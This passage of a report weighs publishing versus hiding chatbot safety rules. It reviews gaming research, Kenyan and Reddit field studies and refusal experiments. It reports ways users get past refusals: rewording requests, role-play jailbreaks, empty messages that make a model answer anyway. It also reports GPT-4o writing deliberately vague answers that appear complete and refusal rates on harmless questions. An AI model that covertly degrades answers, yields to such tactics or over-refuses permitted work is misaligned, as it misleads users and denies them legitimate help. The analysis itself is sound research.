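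The method also works for more than two groups. Dan-Cohen mentions juries, whom courts do not tell about their power to nullify unjust laws. Children, developers and vetted chemists could each be treated as a separate group. He also notes that people in his imaginary world might guess the decision rules from patterns of outcomes, much as users might by probing an AI system.

When the public is told one rule and a different one is applied, however, the arrangement deceives people. Someone who believes that the law never excuses crimes committed under duress may accept a beating rather than commit a minor crime that any judge would have excused. Similarly, if a chatbot's published policy says it never discusses drug doses, but its private instructions allow this in an emergency, a person whose friend has overdosed might not ask. People with lawyers, or with friends on the right forums, can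 find out the real rules. Dan-Cohen concluded that giving the public and officials separate messages is compatible with the rule of law, but that this does not make the practice legitimate and leaves unavoidable moral dilemmas.

His argument is also easier to accept when the secret rule is the more lenient one. As he points out, defendants are unlikely to complain that they expected a punishment and didn't get it. AI companies may be tempted to do the opposite, promising a helpful answer in public and privately telling the model to hold something back. Users who discover this can fairly complain, because they relied on the promise. Acoustic separation therefore justifies giving users less detail much better than it justifies giving them a false account.

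### When the fear of gaming justifies secrecy

Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, attribute gaming to the use of proxies, the measurable signs that stand in for what a decision-maker wants to know. For example, an insurer that wants healthy customers may count the steps on their fitness trackers. A customer who takes up running raises the count and improves their health, but one who straps the tracker to a dog is gaming the system because only the count goes up.

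They list four tactics, and each has a chatbot version. A person can avoid the system by using a product with weaker safeguards. The person can alter their conduct by splitting a request into harmless-looking parts, or alter the input by falsely claiming to be a student. With enough help, the person can confuse the system by flooding it with innocent requests that look suspicious.

Besides keeping a rule secret, designers can counter gaming by changing the rule often, collecting more data or using signs that are hard to alter. Bambauer and Zarsky describe guidelines that told American police to look for drug couriers with a single key on the key ring, fast-food bags and an air freshener. Smugglers who learned the list could tidy their cars. Police have to explain every arrest and most stops, so secrecy isn't a realistic option for them. They can use dogs instead, because large quantities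 of some drugs smell even in a tidy car.

Bambauer and Zarsky weigh gaming by its effects on autonomy, accuracy, wasted effort and the fair distribution of errors, and deliberately don't rank these. A company that looks only at accuracy could easily miss how gaming changes who bears the errors. In traffic stops, for example, innocent drivers have little reason to study police methods and petty criminals have few means to, so a gamed system lets organised smugglers through and innocent people make up a larger share of those it stops. Frequent changes to a system's rules reduce gaming overall but reward the most dedicated gamers.

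Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, think governments and companies exaggerate the danger that people will game disclosed algorithms. They argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if it shows people a feasible way to get a result they don't deserve, and the result is worth the effort. In many systems the data come from third parties, so the people being judged can't easily falsify them. Gaming a complex algorithm may require many coordinated changes. Some factors are so obviously relevant that naming them reveals nothing new. Some people respond to a disclosed credit rule by paying their debts on time, which makes them better borrowers.

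Chatbots lack some of this protection. The user writes the input, so falsifying it takes no hacking, and a language model can make the coordinated changes. But users already expect a ban on weapons advice, so publishing it reveals little. Rewording a question can also correct a mistake, as when the pharmacology student adds that the question is about antidotes.

Where full disclosure is dangerous, Cofone and Strandburg recommend partial disclosure. Banks and credit bureaus already name the factors in their decisions without giving exact weights. A designer can also usually reveal what an algorithm predicts, because the people it scores can't change that choice. For example, a parole algorithm might predict rearrest as a stand-in for violent crime. Disclosing this would let prisoners object that rearrest is not the same as violent crime, without helping them game the algorithm.

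Concern about gaming may also be a pretext for secrecy. Cofone and Strandburg point out that weak proxies are usually the easiest to game, so a decision-maker with a crude system has both a real gaming problem and an excuse for hiding how crude the system is. The motive may also be commercial. Swire's later work, as summarised in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, treats beating competitors and keeping attackers out as separate reasons for secrecy.

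One way to detect a pretext for secrecy is to ask what disclosure would enable someone to do. Cofone and Strandburg quote a police spokesperson in Baltimore County who refused to disclose even the legal requirements for using phone trackers. Knowing whether the police need a warrant seems unlikely to help a criminal evade tracking.

Instead of secrecy, they propose using a better proxy. A software firm that screens applicants by their subscriptions to computer magazines has a rule anyone can game. If it uses grades in software engineering courses instead, it can publish the rule, and applicants who respond by studying become better candidates.

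### A self-harm rule and a weapons classifier

A chatbot might have a rule that it will not describe methods of suicide and will offer support and a crisis line instead. Publishing the rule does little to help anyone get around it, because people can guess it and can claim that their question is for a novel without having read it. A list of the phrases that trigger the safeguard would be more useful to someone trying to avoid attention. Cofone and Strandburg's test therefore favours publishing the rule and withholding the list.

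It is harder to decide whether to disclose what happens next. Suppose some messages lead the company to show the conversation to its staff or alert a relative. A person who knows this may hide how they feel and endanger themselves, which is a reason for secrecy. But of Bambauer and Zarsky's four values, autonomy matters especially here, because someone deciding whether to confide such feelings has a strong claim to know who may read about them. Secrecy would also be hard to maintain because, as with the pit, the first person affected by an alert can tell others.

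People who game a weapons classifier endanger others. Publishing its threshold and strongest trigger words would meet all of Cofone and Strandburg's conditions for harmful gaming, because a poisoner would learn what to change, could change it easily, and would be no more entitled to an answer than before. The company has good reason to withhold these details, but much less reason to hide what the classifier is meant to detect. If toxicologists know that it is meant to detect any mention of toxicology, rather than answers that would help someone make a weapon, they can object to that choice. Disclosing the target would tell a poisoner little that they couldn't learn from a few refusals.

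Error rates need more care because some of them could help attackers. Knowing the share of harmless toxicology questions that the classifier blocks wouldn't help a poisoner get around it, so a company that says it hides this figure to prevent gaming is probably using a pretext. But publishing the share of harmful requests that get through, broken down by technique, would show attackers which techniques work best. The company should keep that breakdown from the public but show it to outside reviewers, who otherwise couldn't judge whether the classifier prevents enough harm to justify its refusals.

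### Withholding a mechanism and disguising an answer

A company can withhold its threshold without misleading anyone. If the student is told that a safeguard acted and that the company doesn't explain how it works, the student knows that something is missing and can look elsewhere. But if the system presents a deliberately vague answer as complete, the student will wrongly believe that it is and revise from it. A farm worker who asks the same question after a pesticide spill may act on the incomplete answer.

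There is still a case for secretly giving weak answers to dangerous users. Many people think it is permissible to lie to a murderer who asks where the victim is hiding, and a poisoner who gets a weak but convincing answer may not realize they have been blocked, as they would after a refusal. But the company rarely knows who is asking. If a classifier flags a thousand people and one is dangerous, the company deceives 999 people who gave it no reason to. The dangerous one may also check the answer against a textbook or another model, which a trusting user is less likely to do.

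A line in the terms of service saying that some answers may be weaker than they look does less to make the practice honest than consent does in a drug trial. Volunteers in a trial agree that they may receive a placebo, and don't know whether they have, but they know which treatment the trial concerns, doctors monitor them, and they can withdraw. The line in the terms of service provides none of these protections, and it gives readers a reason to doubt every answer.

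A specific warning works better. The company could state, where users will see it, that answers about toxicology may leave out details, without marking the answers that do. This is rule disclosure without notice. The student knows to check the answer elsewhere, and the poisoner gets no clear signal from a single message. But the student still can't contest a particular decision.

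## Field studies of people who are told the rules

Researchers have tested outside the laboratory whether people who learn a rule will exploit it, as advocates of secrecy assume, or whether most will follow it, as advocates of disclosure assume. They used real payments in Kenya and the rules of large online communities.

### Paying people to look rich

Digital lenders in Kenya decide how much credit to offer people based on how they use their phones. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, built a similar app for research, and 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi installed it. It recorded over 1,000 features of their phone use, such as how many texts they sent and how long their calls lasted. Financial regulations prevented the team from making loans, so the app paid people through weekly "challenges" instead.

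In some weeks everyone got the same payment whatever they did, so the team could record their normal habits. In other weeks the app paid a randomly chosen amount for one behaviour, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. People's responses showed how easily they could change each habit.

In the last weeks, the team tested disclosure by randomly choosing who would learn how the app classified people. The app offered each person up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it classified them as, for example, a high earner or highly intelligent. Some people saw only the target and the reward. Others also saw the exact formula, with sliders that calculated the payment for any pattern of phone use. One formula in Björkegren and colleagues' 2026 online appendix pays 200 shillings, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent, minus 1 for every 10 texts sent or received in the evening, plus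 5 for every 10 calls made. A chatbot company that published its classifier's score and trigger words would disclose about as much.

### A formula that allows for gaming

An ordinary statistical method finds the habits that go with high income and assumes that people will keep them. The team's "strategy-robust" method predicts how people will change their habits in response to a formula, and picks the formula that will be most accurate after those changes. Jury does the same in the strategic classification game, but the team measured how hard it is for people to change their habits instead of assuming it.

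Suppose the formula pays β cents per call, and a person normally makes x₀ calls a week. Making x calls instead costs them ½c(x − x₀)² in effort, where c is larger for habits that are harder to change. The person does best by choosing

x = x₀ + β/c

Let y be the payment the researchers think the person should get. An ordinary method sets β and a constant α to minimise the average of (y − α − βx₀)². The robust method sets them to minimise the average of (y − α − β(x₀ + β/c))², which uses the habits people will have once the formula is public.

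If c were the same for everyone, they would all change their habits by the same amount, and the designer could correct for it by lowering α. But the team estimated that people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their habits as people at the 10th. Payments therefore depend partly on gaming ability, and more so as β/c rises, so the robust method tends to put less weight on habits that are easy to change.

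The standard formula for income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because high earners sent fewer texts. The team estimated c for texts at 0.035, so the deduction should lead an average person to send about 11 fewer texts a week (0.395 ÷ 0.035). The robust formula deducted only 0.107 cents, which should lead to about three fewer. It kept most of the payment for outgoing calls, which were over ten times as hard to change as texts.

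Designers may not be able to guess these costs. The team asked 171 people, including researchers in related fields, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments for different habits. The costs implied by their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the measured costs.

Companies usually respond to gaming by retraining their models. In the team's simulations, about four rounds of retraining brought a standard formula close to the robust one, but further rounds made it worse. The formula for intelligence eventually became less accurate than before any retraining.

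### The cost of publishing the formula

The team measured how far each payment was from the one the person should have received. The table gives the typical error (the root mean squared error) across all targets. The first row was calculated from weeks when people had no reason to change their habits.

| What people knew | Standard formula | Robust formula |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing to respond to | $3.66 | $3.74 |
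| The target and the reward | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| The full formula | $4.64 | $4.13 |

Publishing the standard formula raised the error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. Replacing a secret standard formula with a published robust one would raise the error by 9.3%, from $3.78 to $4.13. This increase was about 8% in an earlier version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*. Publishing the robust formula raised the error by about 11% compared with keeping it secret.

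These estimates are imprecise. Their standard errors imply a range of roughly 11% to 35% for the standard formula and 1% to 18% for the switch to the robust one. For the income challenge alone, the difference between the two published formulas could easily be due to chance. The formulas were also weak to begin with, since phone habits explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, and a classifier that starts out more accurate could lose more accuracy.

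The middle row is relevant to Cofone and Strandburg's advice to disclose what an algorithm predicts, even if its workings stay secret. People who knew the target had a reason to game the formula, but error rose only from $3.66 to $3.78, which may be chance. They mostly guessed wrong about what the formula rewarded. Only 38.5% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% for people who saw the formula, though most of the individual changes were too uncertain to be strong evidence. This supports telling users what a classifier is meant to detect. However, the participants in Nairobi got feedback once a week, through a payment, while a chatbot user who is guessing at a rule gets it within seconds.

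People also game rules when the stakes are higher. Björkegren and colleagues cite a study from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula that decided who received social benefits. The manipulation that followed was equivalent to 7% of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, a question about flat-screen televisions added to a census was enough to suggest what officials were looking for. It led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a later survey, apparently to seem poorer.

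### Posting the rules where newcomers can read them

Online communities have a different kind of rule, which states how members should behave. *Preventing harassment and increasing group participation through social norms* (Matias, 2019) describes an experiment with a Reddit science forum that had 13 million subscribers. Matias randomly chose which of 2,190 discussions would display an announcement of the community's rules. Newcomers' compliance with the rules was more than 8 percentage points higher in discussions with the announcement.

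The announcement also raised newcomers' participation by 70% on average. One possible reason, according to the abstract of Matias's study, is that visible rules reassure people who would otherwise stay away for fear of harassment. Visible rules may therefore attract the people a community wants, a benefit that models of gaming leave out.

But violations can increase even when the compliance rate rises. Suppose that 70% more newcomers comment, that each comments once, and that compliance rises by 8 points. The number of violations then falls only if fewer than about 19% of newcomers' comments broke the rules beforehand. If 40% did, 100 comments with 40 violations would become 170 comments with 54. A forum may accept more violations in return for a livelier discussion, but a company worried about dangerous answers would have to track the number of violations rather than the compliance rate.

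It is also unclear why newcomers complied. Grüning, Kamin and colleagues (2024) explain in *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* that reminders of this type usually mention who enforces the rules and how. Some newcomers may have learned what the community wanted, and others may have realised that moderators were watching.

Publishing rules can also improve people's opinion of those who enforce them, though perhaps not for long. Leibmann, Weld and colleagues (2025), in *Reddit Rules and Rulers*, tracked 67,545 rules in 5,225 communities for more than five years. After a community added a rule, its members discussed its governance more favourably, but the improvement typically faded after about six months. The study was observational, so something other than the new rule may have caused the improvement.

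### Showing the rule while a person writes

Reddit's Post Guidance tool checks a post against the community's rules while the user is writing it. One large question-and-answer community requires every title to end with a question mark. If a title doesn't, the tool displays a message and blocks the post. Moderators write the rules as text patterns or lists of keywords, and can set the tool to warn users instead of blocking the post.

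In *Post Guidance for Online Communities*, Horta Ribeiro, West and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on 97,616 people in 33 communities that had volunteered. Over 63 days, they enrolled people who began to draft a post and randomly chose who would get the tool. They then followed each person for 28 days. Two of the four authors worked at Reddit.

People with the tool submitted 13% fewer posts but had 5.8% more posts still up after 72 hours, which implies that each submitted post was about 22% more likely to survive. Reddit's automatic filter removed 34.9% fewer of their posts, and other users reported 9.4% fewer. Their posts attracted 28.6% more comments. The tool did not make people more active in the community, and it helped newcomers and experienced members about equally.

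This tool would be ideal for someone trying to evade a filter. It reacts to each edit, so users can try any number of wordings before anyone else sees the post, and with a keyword rule they can see which word to replace. If many people had used it this way, human moderators would probably have removed more disguised posts. Their removals rose by an estimated 2.7%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, so widespread evasion seems unlikely, but a small amount would fit the data.

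The experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from information alone, because when the tool blocks a post, it enforces the rule as well as explaining it. Some people who gave up may have had nothing acceptable to post, while others may have had a good post and lost patience.

### Explaining a removal afterwards

An explanation that arrives after a decision is closer to what a chatbot user gets when a safeguard acts. In *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?*, Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert (2019) analysed 32 million Reddit posts and found that explaining removals to users was associated with lower odds of future removals. They also found no significant advantage for explanations from human moderators over those from bots. This is encouraging for AI companies, which can't have a person explain every refusal.

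The survey in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?* (Jhaver, Appling and colleagues, 2019) found that users were more likely to consider a removal fair, and to post again, if they had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines.

Neither study assigned explanations at random. Moderators may explain more to people who seem sincere, and people who read guidelines may already be more cooperative. Removals could also fall either because users learn to follow the rules or because they learn to hide violations. *Who, Why, and How* (Zhou, Young and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier research on explanations left this question open.

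Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit from 2021 to 2025. They classify a user as compliant if the user keeps posting and moderators don't remove an unusually large share of the later posts. This measure doesn't distinguish people who follow the rules from people who have become good at disguising violations.

The study is more useful for showing when reasons help. For harmful or illegal content, longer messages were associated with more repeat removals, and the association was nearly five times as strong as for problems such as a new account. For formatting mistakes, messages that reasoned through the decision were associated with fewer repeat removals. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasons work when the user has broken a clear rule and can correct the mistake. However, moderators may write longer messages to the worst offenders, which could explain the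 association between length and repeat removals. Most people in the data had no further removals, and only 33 of the 480 combinations of wording and context that the team tested remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing.

### Acting without telling anyone

Platforms also hide content without telling its author. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two randomised trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods, each with 100,000 users. In the first, in 2022, a filter that acted only after a user had reported a comment cut views of offensive comments by 12%. In the second, which began in 2023, an automated detector scored posts almost as soon as users published them and hid those that scored 0.70 or more out of 1. This cut views of offensive posts by 95%. Neither filter significantly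 changed how often people visited the site or posted, and people created as much offensive content as before.

Nobody told users that the platform had acted, and Grüning and Katsaros think this is why users' behaviour didn't change. The trials offer limited evidence on this because Nextdoor randomly assigned readers, comparing people whose feeds hid offensive posts with people whose feeds did not. The trials therefore tested whether seeing less abuse changes people's behaviour, not how people respond when they learn that Nextdoor has hidden their post.

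An earlier study of Facebook, which Grüning and Katsaros summarise, is closer to that question. Facebook deleted some comments and told the people who wrote them, and hid others without notice. People were less likely to post similar comments after a deletion, but hiding comments had no significant effect. Notice may explain the difference, but deletion is also a harsher penalty. In a randomised trial on Twitter, asking people to reconsider offensive replies before sending them reduced offensive tweets both at the time and later. Both results suggest that people need to know about an intervention to learn from it. A chatbot user who unknowingly receives a weakened answer cannot learn from it which requests are acceptable.

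### Scoring rules and conduct rules

Disclosure made the Kenyan formula less accurate but improved behaviour on Reddit, largely because the rules had different purposes. The Kenyan formula was a scoring rule that used proxies for things such as income. Making more calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so the proxies became less informative when people changed their calling habits to get the money. Reddit's rules were mostly conduct rules in Dan-Cohen's sense. A newcomer who reads a rule against harassment and writes a civil comment has done what the moderators wanted, whatever the motive.

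People in the two studies also wanted different things. In Nairobi, the app rewarded anyone who looked like a high earner, whether or not they were. On Reddit, most people presumably wanted their posts to stay up and the moderators wanted acceptable posts, so telling posters the rule helped both.

A chatbot's usage policy resembles Reddit's rules, while the classifier that enforces it is a scoring rule like the Kenyan formula, and probably easier to game. Even among phone habits, some were much easier to change than others. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours.

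Reddit's results may also overstate the benefit of publishing a chatbot's conduct rules. A Reddit user whose post title lacks a question mark can add one and still ask the question. But someone planning a poisoning can't make their request acceptable, so once they learn the rule they can only give up, go elsewhere or disguise the request. A toxicologist whose legitimate work falls within a blocked subject can't get an answer by rewording the question either, and needs some other way to get one.

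### Determined misusers

All these studies measure averages, which can conceal a small group that reacts very differently. If one in a thousand of the 97,616 people in the Post Guidance experiment had been determined to evade the rules, that would have been about 98 people. The tool could have doubled the number of harmful posts those 98 got past moderators without noticeably changing the overall results. In Nairobi, the same proportion would have been one or two people. A company trying to prevent a poisoning needs to know how such people respond to disclosure, even if it makes everyone else behave better.

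The incentives were also modest. The Kenyan app paid at most about $10 a week, and the removal of a Reddit post usually has little consequence for its author. People had days or weeks to learn a rule, and none had a criminal plan that depended on beating it.

Björkegren and colleagues quote a 2015 Bloomberg report about a scam artist with more at stake. The scam artist used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's decisions for several months, worked out its algorithm, took $30,000 in one day and vanished. The lender's secrecy did not prevent the fraud, but it made the work slow and laborious, which may have put off less patient people.

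## Experiments on explained and unexplained chatbot refusals

Several researchers have tested whether giving a reason makes a chatbot's refusal easier to accept, most of them by asking people to rate replies. Ratings can measure whether a reason makes a refusal less annoying, but not whether it helps a student get an answer or a poisoner get past the safeguard.

### Ratings of five kinds of reply

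In an early study, *As an AI language model, I cannot* (Wester, Schrills and colleagues, 2024), about 105 people rated different styles of refusal. They found short refusals without a justification more frustrating and less useful, appropriate and relevant than informative ones.

*Let Them Down Easy!* built on this with a study of 480 people in the United States. Each participant asked simulated chatbots eight harmless-sounding questions, such as a request for interesting experiments with household chemicals, and rated every reply on seven-point scales. Participants first read a motive to adopt. For the chemistry question, they played either a science teacher planning a lesson or someone trying to cause dangerous reactions.

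GPT-4o had written five replies to each question in advance. A bare refusal only declined, an explained refusal added a reason, and a redirection declined but offered related information. The other two were a partially compliant answer and a full answer. Each participant got full answers to four questions and one of each other kind of reply to the remaining four. The averages below are sums of coefficients from the study's regression.

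| Reply | Helpful | Satisfying | Ethically appropriate | Transparent | Frustrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 1.70 | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 |
| Explained refusal | 2.30 | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 |
| Redirection | 2.59 | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 |
| Partial compliance | 3.96 | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 |
| Full answer | 5.38 | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 |

People felt better informed when a refusal included a reason, but most still wanted the answer. Adding a reason raised the refusal's transparency score by 1.53 points, but satisfaction by only 0.77.

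According to the study, partial compliance reduced negative perceptions by more than half compared with a bare refusal, when both are measured against a full answer. A bare refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points over a full answer, while a partial answer raised it by 1.11, which is 61% less. The total frustration score was about a third lower for a partial answer than for a bare refusal.

People's motives made some difference to how they responded to being given a reason for a refusal. Satisfaction with explained refusals was about 2.5 among people with an innocent motive and 3.1 among people with a malicious one. This makes sense, because a teacher who is told that a classroom experiment could enable harm has been wrongly suspected. The paper instead concludes that people with malicious motives reacted worse to refusals, based on individual interaction terms in a second regression. But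 in this design, the motive and the type of reply together determine another term in the same regression, so the individual terms have no clear meaning. Only their sums can be interpreted, and those give the scores of 2.5 and 3.1.

The participants were playing a role, had no stake in the reply, and couldn't respond to it. The questions also included how vaccines work and the benefits of a balanced diet, and almost any safety reason for refusing to answer those would sound absurd. The scores are therefore better evidence about mistaken refusals than about justified ones.

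### Why people liked the vague answers

For partial compliance, GPT-4o was told to write a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and not to say that the reply had limits. People rated these answers slightly more transparent than refusals that gave a reason (4.41 against 4.25), though the difference is small enough to be due to chance. But if people could tell that an answer was concealing something, they should have rated it far less transparent than an open refusal.

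The gap was wider among people with an innocent motive, who rated the vague answers about 4.5 for transparency and the explained refusals about 3.9. People with a malicious motive rated the explained refusals higher, at about 4.6, compared with about 4.3 for the vague answers. So the vague answers seemed more open to the innocent users, the group that a hidden omission would wrong.

One reason may be the survey question, which asked how transparent the reply seemed about decisions on what to disclose. Full answers scored highest even though they withheld nothing and so had no such decision to explain. Participants probably gave credit for helpfulness.

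Participants rated the partial answers 1.34 points less compliant than full ones, compared with 4.18 points for bare refusals, so they seem to have noticed that the partial answers lacked detail. But an answer can also lack detail because the model knows no more or because the question was too broad. Unless the system discloses the safeguard, the pharmacology student can't tell it from these other causes.

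The high score for ethical appropriateness has the same weakness, because nobody told the raters that the omissions were deliberate. The type of reply explained about 22% of the variation in these ethical judgments, and the assigned motive explained less than 0.1%. People apparently judged the chatbot's conduct largely by whether it gave them something. They also rated each reply immediately, before a missing detail could cause them trouble.

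A useful further test would add one sentence to the same vague answer: "This answer leaves out some details for safety reasons." If satisfaction stayed near 4.1, a company could be open about the omission and keep most of the benefit. If it fell towards the 2.8 for an explained refusal, the popularity of partial compliance would depend on hiding the omission.

This matters for training as well as message design. Companies often train chatbots with reward models, programs that score replies as a stand-in for human preferences. The study's six reward models often ranked partial compliance last, and its nine chatbots seldom used it. The paper treats this mismatch with user ratings as something to correct, but a company that simply trained its models to match the ratings would get more hidden interventions.

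### Refusing for ethical reasons

Some evidence on openly qualified answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better reply or a tie. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed 49,938 of these votes and sorted the replies with a trained classifier. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to live data, won 16%, and refusals for ethical or safety reasons won 8%.

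Some replies raised an ethical concern and then attempted the task. These beat ordinary answers 27% of the time, while ethical refusals did so only 4% of the time. People don't seem to mind a stated reservation very much if an answer follows it. But replies like these may have left nothing out. One of Pasch's examples contains a disclaimer about not encouraging gambling, followed by the betting formulas. Such replies show that people tolerate a warning, but not that they tolerate an openly acknowledged omission.

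After adjusting for the models involved and the length of the replies, among other things, Pasch found that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical one by 21. Pasch's ethical category depends on why the model refused, not on its wording, so it includes a plain "I'm sorry, I cannot help with that request" in reply to a question about hacking. The gap therefore doesn't establish that people dislike being lectured. People may also judge a refusal more harshly when a rival answer on the same screen shows that a reply was possible, a comparison most chatbot users don't have.

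The wording did matter within the ethical refusals. Refusals one standard deviation longer won 9 percentage points more often, and those one standard deviation closer in meaning to the question won 1.6 points more often. Long refusals tend to contain reasons, but they also contain alternatives and general politeness, and the data can't separate their effects.

People were somewhat more forgiving when the refusal was easier to justify. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time when an automated moderation tool had flagged the question and 7% when it hadn't. The tool had not flagged the questions behind 70% of ethical refusals, which included some about jokes and cheating in video games. Answering those questions might be better than explaining the refusal at greater length.

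Newer models usually give a reason for refusing, but it rarely identifies a rule. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases the model replied without doing what the prompt asked. Of these refusals, 70% appealed to ethics, for example by calling the request harmful or illegal, and 23% gave no reason. Only 6% cited the company's rules or the model's training, and 1% cited a lack of ability. OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, but by early 2026 the figure was 4% or less.

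Li and colleagues worry that giving moral reasons for a refusal shames or provokes users, though they studied only what models write, not how people react. A moral reason also gives users less to contest than a named rule does, which is a more practical problem. None of the experiments compared moral reasons with named rules.

These experiments also didn't test whether the reasons were true. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, GPT-4o followed instructions to write refusals and made up the reasons for them. A plausible reason can improve a refusal's rating without telling the user why the safeguard acted.

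### When explanations stop helping

People usually put many questions to the same chatbot, so a reason that works once may not keep working. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people in the United States. Each of them read 18 replies to general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The replies included true answers, false answers and, in four of the five groups, refusals:

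- One group saw no refusals.
- Two groups saw 2 refusals in 18, one group with explanations and the other without.
- Two groups saw 4 refusals in 18, again with and without explanations.

Without an explanation, the chatbot said only that it could not answer the question. With an explanation, it also said that it had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

When the chatbot rarely refused, explanations raised satisfaction with its refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale. When it refused often, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could be due to chance. A statistical test confirmed that the benefit of explanations depended on how often the chatbot refused.

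People may lose patience with excuses from a system that keeps failing, or they may have tired of the wording, since the groups with four refusals read each of the two reasons twice. The ratings in *Let Them Down Easy!* fit the second possibility slightly better. Half the replies there were refusals or partial answers, but each person saw only one explained refusal, and it still scored better than an unexplained one. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which possibility is right. A company could reduce repetition by writing more specific reasons, but it would have to refuse less often if the number of refusals is the problem.

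Both refusal rates were high for a safety system. Two refusals in 18 is 11%, while the multi-stage classifier system described earlier refused about one in 2,000 real requests. Most people would therefore see refusals rarely enough for an explanation to help. But a specialist such as a toxicologist might be refused far more often than average, perhaps several times a day, and a fixed sentence of explanation would probably help such users least.

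People's overall opinion of the chatbot was, on average, about the same whether or not it refused, and explanations didn't improve it. This is partly good news for cautious companies, because annoyance at one refusal doesn't necessarily make people dislike the whole product.

Users' ratings of the chatbots varied with their need for cognitive closure, psychologists' term for a desire for definite answers and discomfort with uncertainty. Nahar and colleagues measured this need with six statements, including "I don't like situations that are uncertain." People who scored one standard deviation above the average rated the chatbot that never refused 0.41 points higher than the chatbots that did. For people with average or low scores, there was no clear difference.

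People with a high need for closure were also worse at telling true answers from false ones. They rated true answers 0.72 points more accurate than false ones, compared with 0.93 points among people with a low need. So the users who most favour a chatbot that always answers may also be the easiest for it to mislead, and giving them what they prefer would be a mistake. In this experiment, explaining the refusals didn't raise their overall opinion of the chatbot.

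Even the average participant was more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal, despite rating false answers as less accurate than true ones. Partial compliance, which also conceals a defect, likewise scored better than an honest refusal. A company that chose its safeguards by user satisfaction would therefore have a reason to conceal more.

### From missing knowledge to safety

All the refusals in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues were for lack of knowledge, so the results are limited evidence about safety refusals. A safety reason may imply that the user is dangerous, whereas "I found conflicting information" doesn't accuse the user of anything. The larger penalty for ethical refusals in Chatbot Arena suggests that people would react worse to a safety reason.

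When a chatbot refuses because it lacks good information, it can protect the user from a false answer, whereas a refusal on safety grounds often withholds a correct answer that the user could have used, usually to protect someone else.

Most important for disclosure, users can't exploit being told that a chatbot lacks the knowledge to answer. Rewording a question won't produce information that doesn't exist, and participants in the experiment couldn't reword anything. Explaining a safety refusal, however, can help users reword their requests, honestly or dishonestly. An experiment on knowledge refusals therefore measures part of the benefit of explaining and almost none of the risk.

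The benefit of explanations does seem to carry over to safety refusals, since explanations also improved ratings of the safety refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*. It is plausible that safety explanations also become less effective with repetition, and that people with a high need for closure judge cautious systems more harshly. Both possibilities need testing with safety refusals, and the exact effect sizes shouldn't be assumed to apply to them.

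### What people do after a refusal

A rating can't show whether someone responds to a refusal by adding honest context, giving up, trying another product or disguising the request. Two people might both rate an explanation 5 out of 7, one because it was considerate and the other because it revealed what to change in the request.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied users' behaviour in two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a question and sometimes answers it. Kireyev compared near-identical questions that were refused or answered to see whether a refusal made users less likely to send another message. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and log with enough data, a refusal cut the share of users who continued by 3 to 17 percentage points. There was no clear effect in the other six.

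Across the 13 combinations, only 14% of about 22,000 refused conversations had a further message. The other users may have given up, gone elsewhere or started a new conversation, as some did with exactly the same prompt. Leaving out empty messages, 58% of the messages sent after a refusal repeated or rephrased the request. Another 20% used jailbreak tactics, such as asking the model to play a character with no rules, compared with 6.5% of messages sent after an answer. The sites that supplied the logs attract enthusiasts and testers, who may be more persistent than most people.

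Some users got past refusals without learning anything about the rule behind them. In the logs of GPT-3.5, an older model, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty. An empty message makes the model try again, and in a spot check it often then produced what it had just refused. Withholding the reason for a refusal does little to protect a safeguard that users can get past by asking again.

Kireyev compared refusals with answers and did not test whether explaining a refusal makes a difference. The closest result is that, for one version of GPT-4 Turbo, shorter refusals cut the share of users who continued by 16.6 percentage points and longer ones by 9.6. Perhaps giving reasons keeps people in the conversation, but length is only a rough sign that a refusal gives a reason, and the shorter and longer refusals may have followed different questions. Keeping people in the conversation is also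 not always good, because if most of those who stay are trying again, a refusal that keeps more of them may also lead to more attempts to get around it.

A company could directly test how users respond to explained and unexplained refusals. Kireyev points out that experimenting with whether a chatbot refuses is ethically difficult, because the company would have to answer risky requests that it would otherwise block. Varying only the explanation avoids this problem, since every request in the test can stay blocked. For a low-risk category, the company could randomly show users a bare refusal notice, the name of the rule, or the name of the rule with an invitation to add context. Reviewers could then sort users' next messages into honest clarifications, disguised repeats and new subjects, though they would often have to guess between the first two.

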